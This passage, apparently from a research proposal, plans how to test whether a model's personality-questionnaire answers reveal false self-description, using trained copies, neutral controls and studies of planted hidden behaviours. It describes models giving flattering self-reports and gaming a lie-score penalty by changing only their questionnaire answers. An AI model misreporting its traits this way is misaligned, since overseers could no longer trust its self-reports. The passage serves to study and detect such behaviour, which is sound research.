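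Reactions in full sentences probably teach a model more than ticks on a rating scale would. When Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences as therapy worksheet examples, the effect on other parts of their questionnaire shrank to between half and three-fifths of its size, but no format removed it. Researchers would have to measure the questionnaire-trained copy's behavior rather than assume it had stayed the same.

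They could also hold conduct in place during training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, taught models to report what had influenced their answers, such as a hint from the user, while penalising changes in the answers themselves:

loss = error in the reports + λ × drift from the original behaviour

The weight λ sets how strongly training penalises drift. The penalty reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. More surprisingly, the reports then described the model's current behaviour better than the older behaviour the training examples came from. Where the two differed, the reports matched the current behaviour in 63 to 82 per cent of cases.

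That effect would be a problem in a copy that is supposed to describe itself falsely. But Guo and colleagues found it mainly when the training reports were close to the truth, and flattering questionnaire answers would not be. The method is therefore a promising template, though nobody seems to have tried it with personality scores.

The copy trained on neutral replies serves as a control because training can shift a model's self-descriptions whatever its content. In three of Wu and colleagues' models, this neutral training raised the share of answers expressing a sense of worth by 14 to 24 percentage points. Without such a copy, researchers could mistake that rise for an effect of the questionnaire training.

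Two recent studies show why it is useful to include cases where the right answer is known. In *The Quine Test* (2026), one model described its preferences and a second model tried to reproduce them from the description. When an explicit policy had set the preferences, the description improved the match by .185, nearly as much as the policy text itself (.198). The models' ordinary self-descriptions did not improve the match. Without the policy condition, a reader could have attributed that failure to the second model.

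*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* tested models with seven planted behaviours and one with none. Its method had an average hit rate of .66, compared with .39 for an earlier method. On the model with nothing planted, the earlier method failed mostly by reporting quirks the model didn't have. A virtue scale could make the same kind of mistake, and the neutral copies would reveal it.

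### A result that would count as success

For one of the 12 base models, a successful scale might give these invented results:

| Copy | Agreeableness score | Rude users answered patiently | False-claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 14 | 40% | 0.30 |
| Questionnaire answers | 18 | 40% | 0.70 |
| Considerate conduct | 18 | 70% | 0.30 |

Researchers can distinguish the last two copies by their false-claim rates but not by their agreeableness scores. The virtue items should exclude patience and anything else the conduct training covers. Otherwise the third copy could pass because it had learned those virtues, and researchers would learn nothing about traits outside the scale.

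The scale would get a base model right if the questionnaire-trained copy had the higher false-claim rate. Guessing would be right half the time and would have about a 2 per cent chance of getting at least ten of the 12 right. Ten is therefore a reasonable target, as long as the researchers fix the target, items and limits in advance and develop the items on other models. Blandfort and Pawar set a good precedent by tuning their questions on one part of the data and scoring them once on a part they had set aside.

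Success on specially trained copies wouldn't show that the scale works on released models, whose training mixes many influences. For released models, the false-claim rate would have to improve predictions of conduct already based on the trait score and other models' behaviour. Self-reports have a poor record of adding to what other models' behaviour predicts. When Blandfort and Pawar allowed for the average behaviour of other models, a model's predictions of its own behaviour from a description of the situation added almost nothing (.04, indistinguishable from zero). Predictions made after seeing the exact test items added a little (.12).

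Training the copies would require only modest hardware, since Wu and colleagues ran all their experiments on two workstation graphics cards. Most of the work would go into the behavioural record. Thirty virtues with 300 checks each come to 9,000 tests per model, and a researcher could instead spend that effort observing how the model treats rude users. For any single trait, direct observation would probably be better. The scale is worth building only if researchers could use one record to help judge many traits, or traits that are hard to observe.

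Developers could also use such records to train models instead of screening them. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes rewarding a model when the traits it reports match its behaviour on separate tasks, but does not test the idea for traits. A model can avoid a penalty on lie scores by changing only its questionnaire answers. It could earn the proposed reward by behaving as it claims to or by describing its actual behaviour. Either would make its self-report more accurate, at least for behaviour the training tasks cover.
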